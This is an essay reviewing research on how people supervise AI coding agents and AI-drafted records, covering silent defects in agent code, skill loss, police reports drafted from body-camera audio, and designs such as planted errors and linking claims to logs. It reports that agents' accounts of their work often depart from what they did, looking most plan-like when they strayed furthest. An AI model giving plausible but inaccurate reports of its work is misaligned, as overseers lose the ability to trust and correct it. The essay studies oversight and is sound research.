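A programmer supervising a coding agent can run the code as well as read the agent's explanation. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 programmers used that advantage. Each worked through six short Python tasks, and in each task an agent wrote a function directly into the file. Two functions were correct. Two had a visible failure, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which the check did not catch.

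The researchers warned all participants that the check covered only basic behaviour. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or rewrite the function. They could not move on until the check passed, so visible failures have no detection rate to compare with the rate for silent defects.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The rate varied widely by task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

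Participants left 43 silent defects in place and handed over 34 of them (79 per cent) with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident about defects they had fixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone on the repair.

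Most of the people who missed a defect had looked for one. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the programmer did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

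Participants fixed the two remaining defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, the programmer ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. Neither was likely to expose the defect in the billing function. A useful test would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. To think of that test, a programmer has to consider what the function should do with a refund, as she would have had to if she had written it herself. In another five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but misread it.

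More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. These results fit Bainbridge's point that an operator can't judge a machine's work without knowing what the machine should have done.

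Visible errors may make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, a single success was enough to make people less alert, and supervisors of a reliable agent see far more than one success between failures.

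Participants improved from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. More of their checks exposed the defect and they were better at recognising it, though they did not check more often. Their confidence barely changed. Real supervisors rarely get such feedback on silent defects, at least not promptly.

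All the participants had an agent, so the experiment does not show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. Programmers also write "less than or equal to" by accident without an agent. The tasks were short, and at least one participant put in less effort because nothing was at stake.

### How developers check agents at work

People with more at stake do not necessarily check more closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent as it ran, and mostly skimmed its trace when they looked at it. They reviewed the result afterwards and had several ways to keep the review manageable.

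Many developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan said. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and ignored what the agent did between the plan and the result. This is risky because agents often depart from their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports may resemble the plan most when the agent has departed from it furthest. Such reports also contain little information. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which was wrong when the code had silent defects.

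Some developers relied on an agent most for work they knew least about. One who had released a feature in Go, an unfamiliar programming language, had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another described their understanding of code written by an agent as "very surface level" and had spent a long time changing something as small as a font size. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, found that several software practitioners skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. One felt that following it closely would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

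These shortcuts are often sensible. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and some let an agent run freely on a prototype but inspected every line of code that colleagues would depend on. Interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers missed, and these took place in the summer of 2025, when agents were much less capable.

### When a plausible account is good evidence

In several of these studies, people took a plausible account of the process, such as the sensible steps in the flowchart, the agreed plan or the fluent explanation, as evidence that the result was right. They had some reason to do this. When a colleague describes a careful method, the answer is usually more likely to be right, partly because someone who had not done the work would struggle to describe it.

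An agent's account of its work is good evidence that the result is right only if the account would have looked different had the result been wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets 700 of 1,000 tasks right, and that its account looks reasonable for 95 per cent of those tasks and 85 per cent of the ones it gets wrong. A supervisor will then see 920 reasonable accounts, of which 665 belong to right answers, so reading a reasonable account should raise her confidence from 70 per cent to only 72. If her confidence rises much further, reading the account has made her judgement worse. She learns little from it because the agent can write a reasonable account almost as often when it has failed.

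The refund test is much better evidence, because a function that ignores refunds will fail it. Checking the shopping cart is also much better evidence, because it does not depend on the agent's description.

Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows that a plausible result can mislead people about the process too. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) followed scientists who were testing how well agents did ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to work out how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was meant to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed if the scientists had checked only its output.

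When the scientists reviewed how the agent had reached those figures, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but with different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. The scientists caught this by reading a record of the agent's work, so such records can be worth reading. But they were evaluating the agent, so they had a reason to read closely, and they knew which step to look for.

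Even experts can have trouble catching an error when the evidence looks the same with or without it. In another task, an agent had to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The project's lead researcher would first check a graph of the left and right legs, which should move alternately. This quickly exposes some serious mistakes, but not a shift of one frame. Python numbers the frames of a video from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the legs on the graph still alternate.

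People who know the subject can still catch errors that agents overlook. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents. These modest shares come from a record of corrections, which would not include errors that nobody noticed. The agents tended to find problems by going through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

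## Software engineers who delegate the work as well as the record

People who can tell that an AI's result makes no sense have usually done similar work themselves. Software engineers gain that judgement by writing programs, finding out why they fail and fixing them. They have also written descriptions of their changes and, after serious failures, incident reviews explaining what went wrong. An engineer can delegate both the programming and the writing to a coding agent, although she can still read and run the code.

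If an engineer delegates both the programming and its documentation and later misses an error, the cause could be that she didn't write the code or that she didn't describe it. The air traffic control experiments took away only the writing. Researchers studying engineers have mostly varied who does the programming and ignored who describes it.

### Learning a library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Half were randomly assigned an AI assistant, and the rest worked without one. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window, could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had written instructions, web search and 35 minutes for two tasks, such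 as writing a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran. Neither group had to write an account of the work.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It covered the concepts behind Trio, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining faults). The AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower.

Anthropic gives the average scores as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a gap of 17 percentage points that other papers have misquoted as a 17 per cent reduction. The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the AI group's average was about a quarter lower. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

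The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by resolving these errors. Of the skills on the quiz, debugging is the closest to catching an agent's mistakes. But people answering a quiz question about faulty code presumably already know that there is a fault.

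Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the group "mostly junior". The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. The trial therefore shows that people learned less of something new when they had AI, but it did not test whether they lose skills they already have.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used it:

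| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
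| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood more may have asked better questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the lower average score among people with AI as a causal effect, because Shen and Tamkin assigned access at random, but treats the differences between ways of using it as only descriptive.

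Nine people pasted the AI's code into their files and another nine typed it out by hand. The two groups had similar quiz scores, which is consistent with Bainbridge's doubts about copying down numbers.

Participants with AI seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their learning lower than the other participants rated theirs, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Chen's students had been less perceptive about their AI-written notes.

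Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss than a chat window, because agents leave people even less to do. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's own engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59 per cent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it, so most were still taking an active part.

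Some nevertheless felt they knew less about their systems. One said that debugging by hand had meant reading a lot of code and documentation that did not solve the problem but showed how the system worked. Claude went straight to the problem, so the engineer learned less about the system along the way. Another used to be able to recall how tools were configured when talking to colleagues, but now had to ask the AI. These engineers described losing knowledge of a particular system, which is closer to a loss of situation awareness than to a loss of programming skill.

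Other engineers worried that relying on Claude might wear away the coding skills they need to supervise it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators. In one security engineer's example, it took experience to see that a solution Claude had proposed was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest.

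Several colleagues disagreed. One said the AI still made them think problems through, and that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Many had taken on work outside their speciality, and one engineer who normally worked on servers had built a complicated user interface. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. One admitted their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary.

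This last argument is weaker for a supervisor than for someone who only writes code. An engineer who has to write a program knows that she needs her old skills and can practise them, but a supervisor has no sign that she needs hers when an agent's work contains a silent defect.

Some engineers questioned whether the old skills would still matter. One compared the change to memory management, which most programmers stopped doing by hand when newer programming languages did it for them, but added that most had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. The comparison is reassuring only if AI is reliable enough that people rarely have to check its work.

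Anthropic did not test its staff, so none of this shows how much skill anyone lost or gained. The staff were answering their employer's questions about its own product, and their answers were not anonymous. Anthropic also cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Anthropic's staff could misjudge their own skills as easily.

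The company's usage logs show that people were becoming less involved. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Agents have become much more capable since then.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that messy code written in a hurry will cause later. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its software. A team can have cognitive debt even if its code is well written.

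Nobody on a large project understands every line of code, and programmers relied on code they didn't fully understand long before AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for their present or future work. A payment system that nobody can explain creates much more debt than a throwaway prototype, which may create almost none.

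Storey's main example is a team of students who built a product during a university course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes getting lost in personal projects after he had AI add whole features and didn't review the code. Each new feature became harder to reason about.

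The student team had also failed to write down the reasons for its decisions. Storey calls this "intent debt" and treats it as a separate problem because it concerns what is missing from the documents rather than from people's understanding. But because the team had both problems, its case doesn't show which did more harm. Better records might have been enough for the students to make progress again, regardless of who had written the code.

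AI could write those records, but Storey warns against having it write both the documentation and the code, since a team might then appear to understand a system that nobody had thought through. Storey also acknowledges an unresolved dispute, which is in effect about whether storage or encoding matters more. Some practitioners want AI to recover the reasons behind a program and write them down, while others think the main value of documentation is what people learn by creating it.

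*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) connects cognitive debt to supervision with a hypothetical example, in which a company's design rules require all database requests to go through one part of the program. An agent asked to speed up a product catalogue sends requests directly to the database. The catalogue gets faster and all the tests pass. An engineer might notice the violation, but only if they remember the rule. The next agent works on a program that is harder to understand, so that agent's errors are harder to notice too. This is a reasonable account of how the debt could grow, but the paper offers no data.

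Most of the evidence for cognitive debt is still anecdotal. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, including 58 articles by practitioners and only five research preprints. The practitioners suggested several warning signs, such as taking longer to recover from failures, but messy code could also slow recovery. One source acknowledged that its proposed measures did not capture human understanding directly.

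Controlled experiments support part of the idea. Besides the Anthropic trial, Tavantzis and colleagues describe a study by Alakmeh and others in which people who let AI direct their programming completed their tasks but were less able to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. These experiments show that individuals can produce working code without understanding it, but not that this gap in understanding grows over months or that colleagues fail to fill it.

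### Studies that follow developers for longer

At least two studies published in 2026 followed developers over time, but neither measured what the developers understood. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova et al., 2026) analysed two years of code-editor records from 800 developers and surveyed 62 professionals. Developers who used AI wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. They may have deleted more because they were correcting the AI carefully, or because they were accepting poor code and replacing it later.

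*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked professional engineers how their work had changed. Most thought they were spending less time on the development tasks in the study, with the largest drop in writing code, and the balance shifted modestly towards checking it. People concerned about supervision worry about this change in role, but an engineer can spend a larger share of her time checking code and still become worse at it.

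Evidence from other kinds of learning suggests that it matters who does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which about a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics. Compared with students without AI, those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. In another trial of 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. The paper cautions that the researchers randomised the tools people had, not how much thinking they did. Both trials also studied people learning a skill, so they cannot show how fast an expert's skill fades when an agent takes over her work.

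### Explaining code that AI wrote

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing documentation. Seventy-eight students and recent graduates of short programming courses had up to 90 minutes to build a website for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, a second could freely accept code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a third used the same AI but had to explain each substantial piece of code in their own words before adding it.

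A second AI model scored these explanations from 1 to 5. To pass, participants had to explain why the code worked, not just what it did. Those who failed received guiding questions from the model and tried again. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and introduced a bug into every participant's program. The bug made the website show a course as added before the database confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

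| | No AI | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the finished website | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time (minutes) | 88.4 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| Participants who later fixed the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

People who had explained the code were much more likely to fix the bug, even though AI had written the code for both groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 14 to 63 percentage points, so the benefit could be modest or very large. The software stored the length of each explanation but not the text, so participants could not have consulted their explanations later. The experiment therefore tested the encoding function without the storage function.

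The study tested more than the act of explaining. The third group spent 16 minutes longer on the task, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down may have helped in itself. The guiding questions also amounted to tutoring. The prompt asked specifically how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to what the program currently holds or displays, and the bug was a fault in that handling. Of those in the third group who fixed it, 64 per cent said they had known where to look only because of the explanations. Writing a change description does not give an engineer this kind of hint about the next failure.

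Sankaranarayanan also calculates each group's "epistemic debt" by subtracting the percentage of people who fixed the bug from the group's average website score. The debt was 69.3 for the group with unrestricted AI, 27.6 for the group that used AI and explained its code, and −4.0 for the group without AI. This measure is misleading, and the repair rates are more informative, because a group can lower its debt by building a worse website. The lower website score of the group without AI accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between its debt and that of the group that explained its code.

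Participants knew the program had a fault, so the experiment measured how well they could diagnose and repair it, not whether they would have noticed it. They were also beginners, and the repair task came immediately after they built the program. Experienced engineers might benefit less from explaining code they can already read, though the benefit might be greater if they had to remember the explanation a month later.

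### Separating the record from the work

To separate the two losses, researchers would have to vary who writes the code and who writes the record independently:

| | Engineer writes the record | AI writes the record |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer writes the code | Delegates neither | Delegates only the record |
| Agent writes the code | Delegates only the work | Delegates both |

To isolate the effect of delegating documentation, a study could compare engineers who delegate only the work with engineers who delegate both the work and its documentation. An AI agent would write the code for everyone. One group would write their own change descriptions and incident reviews, while the other would approve versions written by AI. Both groups would spend the same amount of time with the code, since otherwise the writers might do better because they had looked at it for longer. Weeks later, the researchers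 would plant silent defects in new changes to the same programs and count how many each group caught.

Change descriptions would be easier to study than incident reviews. An engineer can describe a change after reading it, but to explain a failure she usually has to investigate it, which is part of the work. An experiment on incident reviews would again mix the benefits of writing with those of doing the task, unless an agent gave both groups the same findings.

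Studying loss of skill would take a longer experiment than studying loss of awareness. To study awareness, researchers could have each engineer describe a random half of her agent's changes, then compare how well she understood the two halves. This design would not work for skill, because practice on one change could make her better at checking all of them. Researchers would have to assign whole teams to one way of working for months and test their debugging before and after. Writing descriptions might keep engineers informed about a program without preserving their debugging skill, since describing a change does not make them struggle with errors the way the programmers without AI did in Anthropic's trial.

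Some software teams already use or recommend something similar. The practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest recording why a change is needed and which alternatives the team considered. One describes setting up an agent to quiz the developer and block a change until she can explain it. Tavantzis and colleagues advise engineers to explain in their own words what a change does before accepting it. Storey recommends that teams review failures together to rebuild their understanding. These are proposals and personal accounts, and the review contains no measurements of whether they work.

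*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (November 2026) states that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. It aims to compare this debt in junior and senior developers by measuring how well they recover from errors and explain or modify AI-written code.

Researchers who compare the two ways of keeping records will also have to check that the engineers assigned to write their own records do so without AI. In an early pilot for Anthropic's trial, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by recruiting from a different platform and watching recordings of people's screens, which would be much harder to do in a workplace for several months.

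## Designs meant to keep the supervisor informed

Organisations that have handed their records to AI are unlikely to go back to writing them all by hand, so researchers and vendors have looked for less laborious ways to keep supervisors informed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists more than twenty measures for people who oversee AI agents, including planted errors, regular work without AI and enforced breaks. It is a position paper and does not test any of them. Other researchers have tested some of these measures, but usually in tasks that involved no report writing.

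Police reports are a useful example because one company, Axon, has already built several such measures into a product that officers use.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some American police officers now start their incident reports from a draft that Axon's Draft One generates from body camera audio, instead of writing them from scratch. The officer was at the scene and made the decisions there, so she knows about as much about the event as a doctor with an AI scribe knows about a consultation.

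Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. The officer chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and can add details by speaking or typing. A language model then writes the narrative. The model receives only words, so it cannot mention that a driver was swaying unless somebody said so. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and decide, which means they do some of the composing at the scene.

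In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested whether Draft One saves time by randomly assigning 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use it or to write as usual. Across 755 reports, the officers with Draft One were not significantly faster. Reports there had previously taken 55 minutes on average, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes. They could have missed a smaller saving, but were very unlikely to miss the 82 per cent saving that an officer had claimed in an Axon press release.

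Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, said in Just Science's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers who used the tool still believed it had saved them time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after three months because they found no significant savings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said the time officers spent reviewing drafts had cut into the time they saved on writing.

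Adams and others later had 92 experienced police supervisors rate 80 reports. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of them, but the supervisors did not know this. They rated those 20 significantly lower for accuracy, at about the 36th percentile instead of the 50th, according to a post by the ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union), which opposes the technology. But they approved about 22 per cent of each kind of report, according to the study's abstract. The supervisors judged how accurate the reports seemed, so their ratings do not measure how many errors the officers had left in the reports.

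Neither study tested whether officers caught the AI's mistakes or remembered the incident later. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes the nearest thing to a test, a demonstration in which an officer in Arvada, Colorado, took a staged report of a stolen car. The AI's draft misspelt the victim's surname and said "bank pen" instead of "vape pen". The officer corrected both errors and finished editing within ten minutes, but he had just spoken to the victim and was demonstrating the software to a journalist.

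### Composing the record from pieces

One way to preserve the encoding function of a report is to have AI supply the facts and leave the supervisor to write the report. At a factory, the software might list 30 events from the shift. The supervisor would pick the six that matter, put them in order and write the sentences that connect them. To do this, she would have to decide, for instance, whether the pressure drop at two o'clock was related to the stoppage at three.

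The main support for this design is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which students understood lectures best when they built their notes from short AI-written summaries. Nobody appears to have repeated it with working supervisors or counted the errors people catch. Besides taking time, the design may leave supervisors unsure which ideas were their own, since Zindulka and colleagues found that people who reword an AI's ideas often remember them as theirs. Software could reduce this risk by keeping a visible mark on every piece that came from the AI.

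Draft One requires much less composing. Where the audio lacks something a report needs, the draft contains a bracketed placeholder, such as "[INSERT observations of the parking lot and surrounding area]" in the Arvada demonstration. The officer cannot submit the report while the placeholder remains. The placeholders make sensible use of her memory, because they are for things the microphone could not pick up. But she can also delete them without adding the missing information.

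The AI also determines where the gaps go. If nobody mentioned a second man standing by the car, the draft may have no gap for him. In an experiment with study guides, Klopukh found that filling in blanks helped people only with questions about those blanks. Similarly, an officer who fills every gap in a draft may feel that she has finished the report even though she hasn't gone back over the whole incident.

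Agencies can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words in a draft. Deleted and moved words count as changes, so an officer can meet the requirement by deleting a paragraph. Even genuine editing is poor evidence that an officer has checked the draft, as the studies of doctors suggested.

### Writing a short account first

Another design has the supervisor write a few lines before she sees the AI's report, for example on what she thinks happened, what caused it and what she would check next. This preserves some of the encoding function and gives her an independent view to compare with the AI's. The comparison makes omissions easier to notice, such as a sticking valve that she mentioned and the AI did not.

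The best-known test of this idea concerns decisions rather than reports. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion straight away, with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. These last three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Because the main result combines the three designs, it supports slowing people down in general more strongly than it supports having them decide first.

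A later experiment had less favourable results. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice, and asked some of them to record a provisional opinion before seeing it. Those radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The extra step did not lengthen the task, which suggests that recording an opinion can take little extra time when people have to form one anyway.

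The Yale medical students wrote whole notes before seeing the AI's version, but some still seem to have followed the AI in leaving out how long the symptoms had lasted. A design that has supervisors write first therefore also needs to make them resolve each difference between their note and the AI's. Software could list the differences and prompt the supervisor to say which version is right and why.

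Police officers have a further reason to write their own account first. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, argues that an officer's memory and the video are separate pieces of evidence, and that seeing a draft based on the recording can alter the memory. With Draft One, the officer is asked to sign that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". She does this after reading the AI's version, so if it has changed what she remembers, she can sign in good faith and still be wrong.

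Stanley proposes that officers record a spoken account for software to transcribe and tidy up, and that agencies keep the recording. Adams suggests on the podcast that officers give the AI an outline, rough notes or their own spoken words, then edit every sentence of its draft. Draft One partly allows this, since officers can narrate an incident and even generate a report from the narration alone. But narration is optional, and Axon's system does not store what officers say or type. An agency that wanted to compare an officer's first account with the final report would have to record the first account some other way.

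Writing first works only if the supervisor has seen something other than the AI's report. The officer was at the scene, but the supervisor of a coding agent would have to open the changed files or run the program before she had anything to write, and that would be most of the work.

### Linking claims to the log

Linking each claim in a report to the log entry that supports it can help a supervisor check the report without remembering the work. When an agent writes "all tests pass", she can click the sentence to see the command that ran the tests and its output. If the log contains no such command, the software can mark the claim as unsupported. These links improve the record's storage function but do little for its encoding function.

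People seem to use source material well when they get the right parts of it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a few relevant paragraphs helped people about as much as the full article. But the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built around linked evidence raised confidence in wrong answers without clearly improving accuracy, perhaps because its ticks came from the agent's own trace. A safer design would link only to records that the agent did not write, and leave out the ticks.

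A link also cannot lead to something the report never mentions. To find omissions, software has to start from the log and list important actions that the report leaves out. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested did better when they worked in roughly this way, though they still missed most omissions.

Draft One shows the transcript beside the draft, which lets an officer check a quotation quickly. When an agency creates a new type of user account, however, its users can by default read the transcripts and generate drafts, but they cannot watch the video until an administrator allows it. They could therefore confirm that the draft matches the transcript without noticing that the transcript was wrong.

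### Spells of manual work

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators could take manual control briefly in each shift. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea in 1996. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel while an automated system looked after the engines. The automation occasionally failed to deal with a fault, and the participants were supposed to notice.

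During the first 40 minutes, all participants detected few of these failures. Some then ran the engine system by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In the remaining 40 minutes, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had relied on the automation throughout. The improvement was similar whether everyone in a group ran the system by hand or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

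This design has more direct evidence than the others that it helps people catch an automated system's errors, but the experiment does not show why it works. Ten minutes of manual control might have refreshed the participants' understanding of the engines or simply broken the monotony. The benefit may also fade within hours. Nobody in the experiment kept a record, so it did not test whether writing reports by hand would help.

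For someone who supervises agents, a manual spell would mean occasionally doing a whole task without AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, calls for employers to require such practice, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend it, partly so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. The practice addresses the loss of both skill and awareness, but it takes a lot of time. A pilot can hand-fly an approach in minutes, whereas a programming task that an agent finishes in half an hour might take a person a day.

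### Planted errors

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a weapon, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Many airports address this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. After the screener decides, the machine tells her it was a test. The planted weapons keep her expecting to find something, give her feedback and let her employer measure how many she misses. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses during later periods when targets were rare. This was again a laboratory result, and airports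 would struggle to confirm it with real weapons because screeners come across so few.

Agencies can set Axon's Draft One to add absurd sentences to a draft and block the report until the officer removes them. Axon's examples include a spy network of "highly trained squirrels" and a decision to settle a suspect's fate by rock-paper-scissors.

An officer can spot a planted sentence about a squirrel while skimming, without remembering anything about the incident. Catching it shows that she looked at the page, but not that she checked the facts. A more demanding test would change which of two men admitted to drinking, or remove the sentence in which a witness said she was unsure. Biro's simulation put errors of this kind in AI-drafted replies to patients, and the doctors missed most of them.

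Realistic planted errors are dangerous in an official record because one that slipped through could help convict somebody. The software would have to reveal and remove them all as soon as the officer signed, before anyone else could read the report. Even the harmless version has had problems. According to the EFF, Axon told a Colorado police department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

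Few agencies seem to want planted errors. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Police departments in Arvada and Westminster, Colorado, turned the setting off, while departments in nearby Frederick and Wheat Ridge use it, according to Westword.

Measuring one person's performance with planted errors also takes a long time. A supervisor who encounters two a day encounters ten in a working week. If she catches five, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. After ten weeks and 100 planted errors, the uncertainty shrinks to about ten percentage points either way. Feedback may help her sooner. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, although they had also had more practice by then.

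Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the errors a supervisor misses to decide when that person needs a break or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without supervising any better.

### Directing attention to a few decisions

All these designs require more work from the supervisor. Software could instead choose what deserves her attention. Most of an agent's actions are routine, but a few, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis, can change the meaning of the result.

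Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a system that finds the decisions a user should check. It first breaks the record of a session into pieces of evidence, each with a reference to its source. It then groups the pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded, and connects related groups in a graph. This part uses fixed rules rather than a language model. A language model then reads the organised evidence and lists the decisions, with links to the evidence for each.

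The researchers tested the system on several kinds of problem. In one, they put five silent defects into each program. In another, they took real programming sessions from SWE-chat, cut each one off just before the user objected to something, and asked the model to identify the decision that had caused the objection. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for four of the eight models, first with the original material and then with the organised evidence:

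| Model | Locating silent defects | Finding evidence for the user's later objection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

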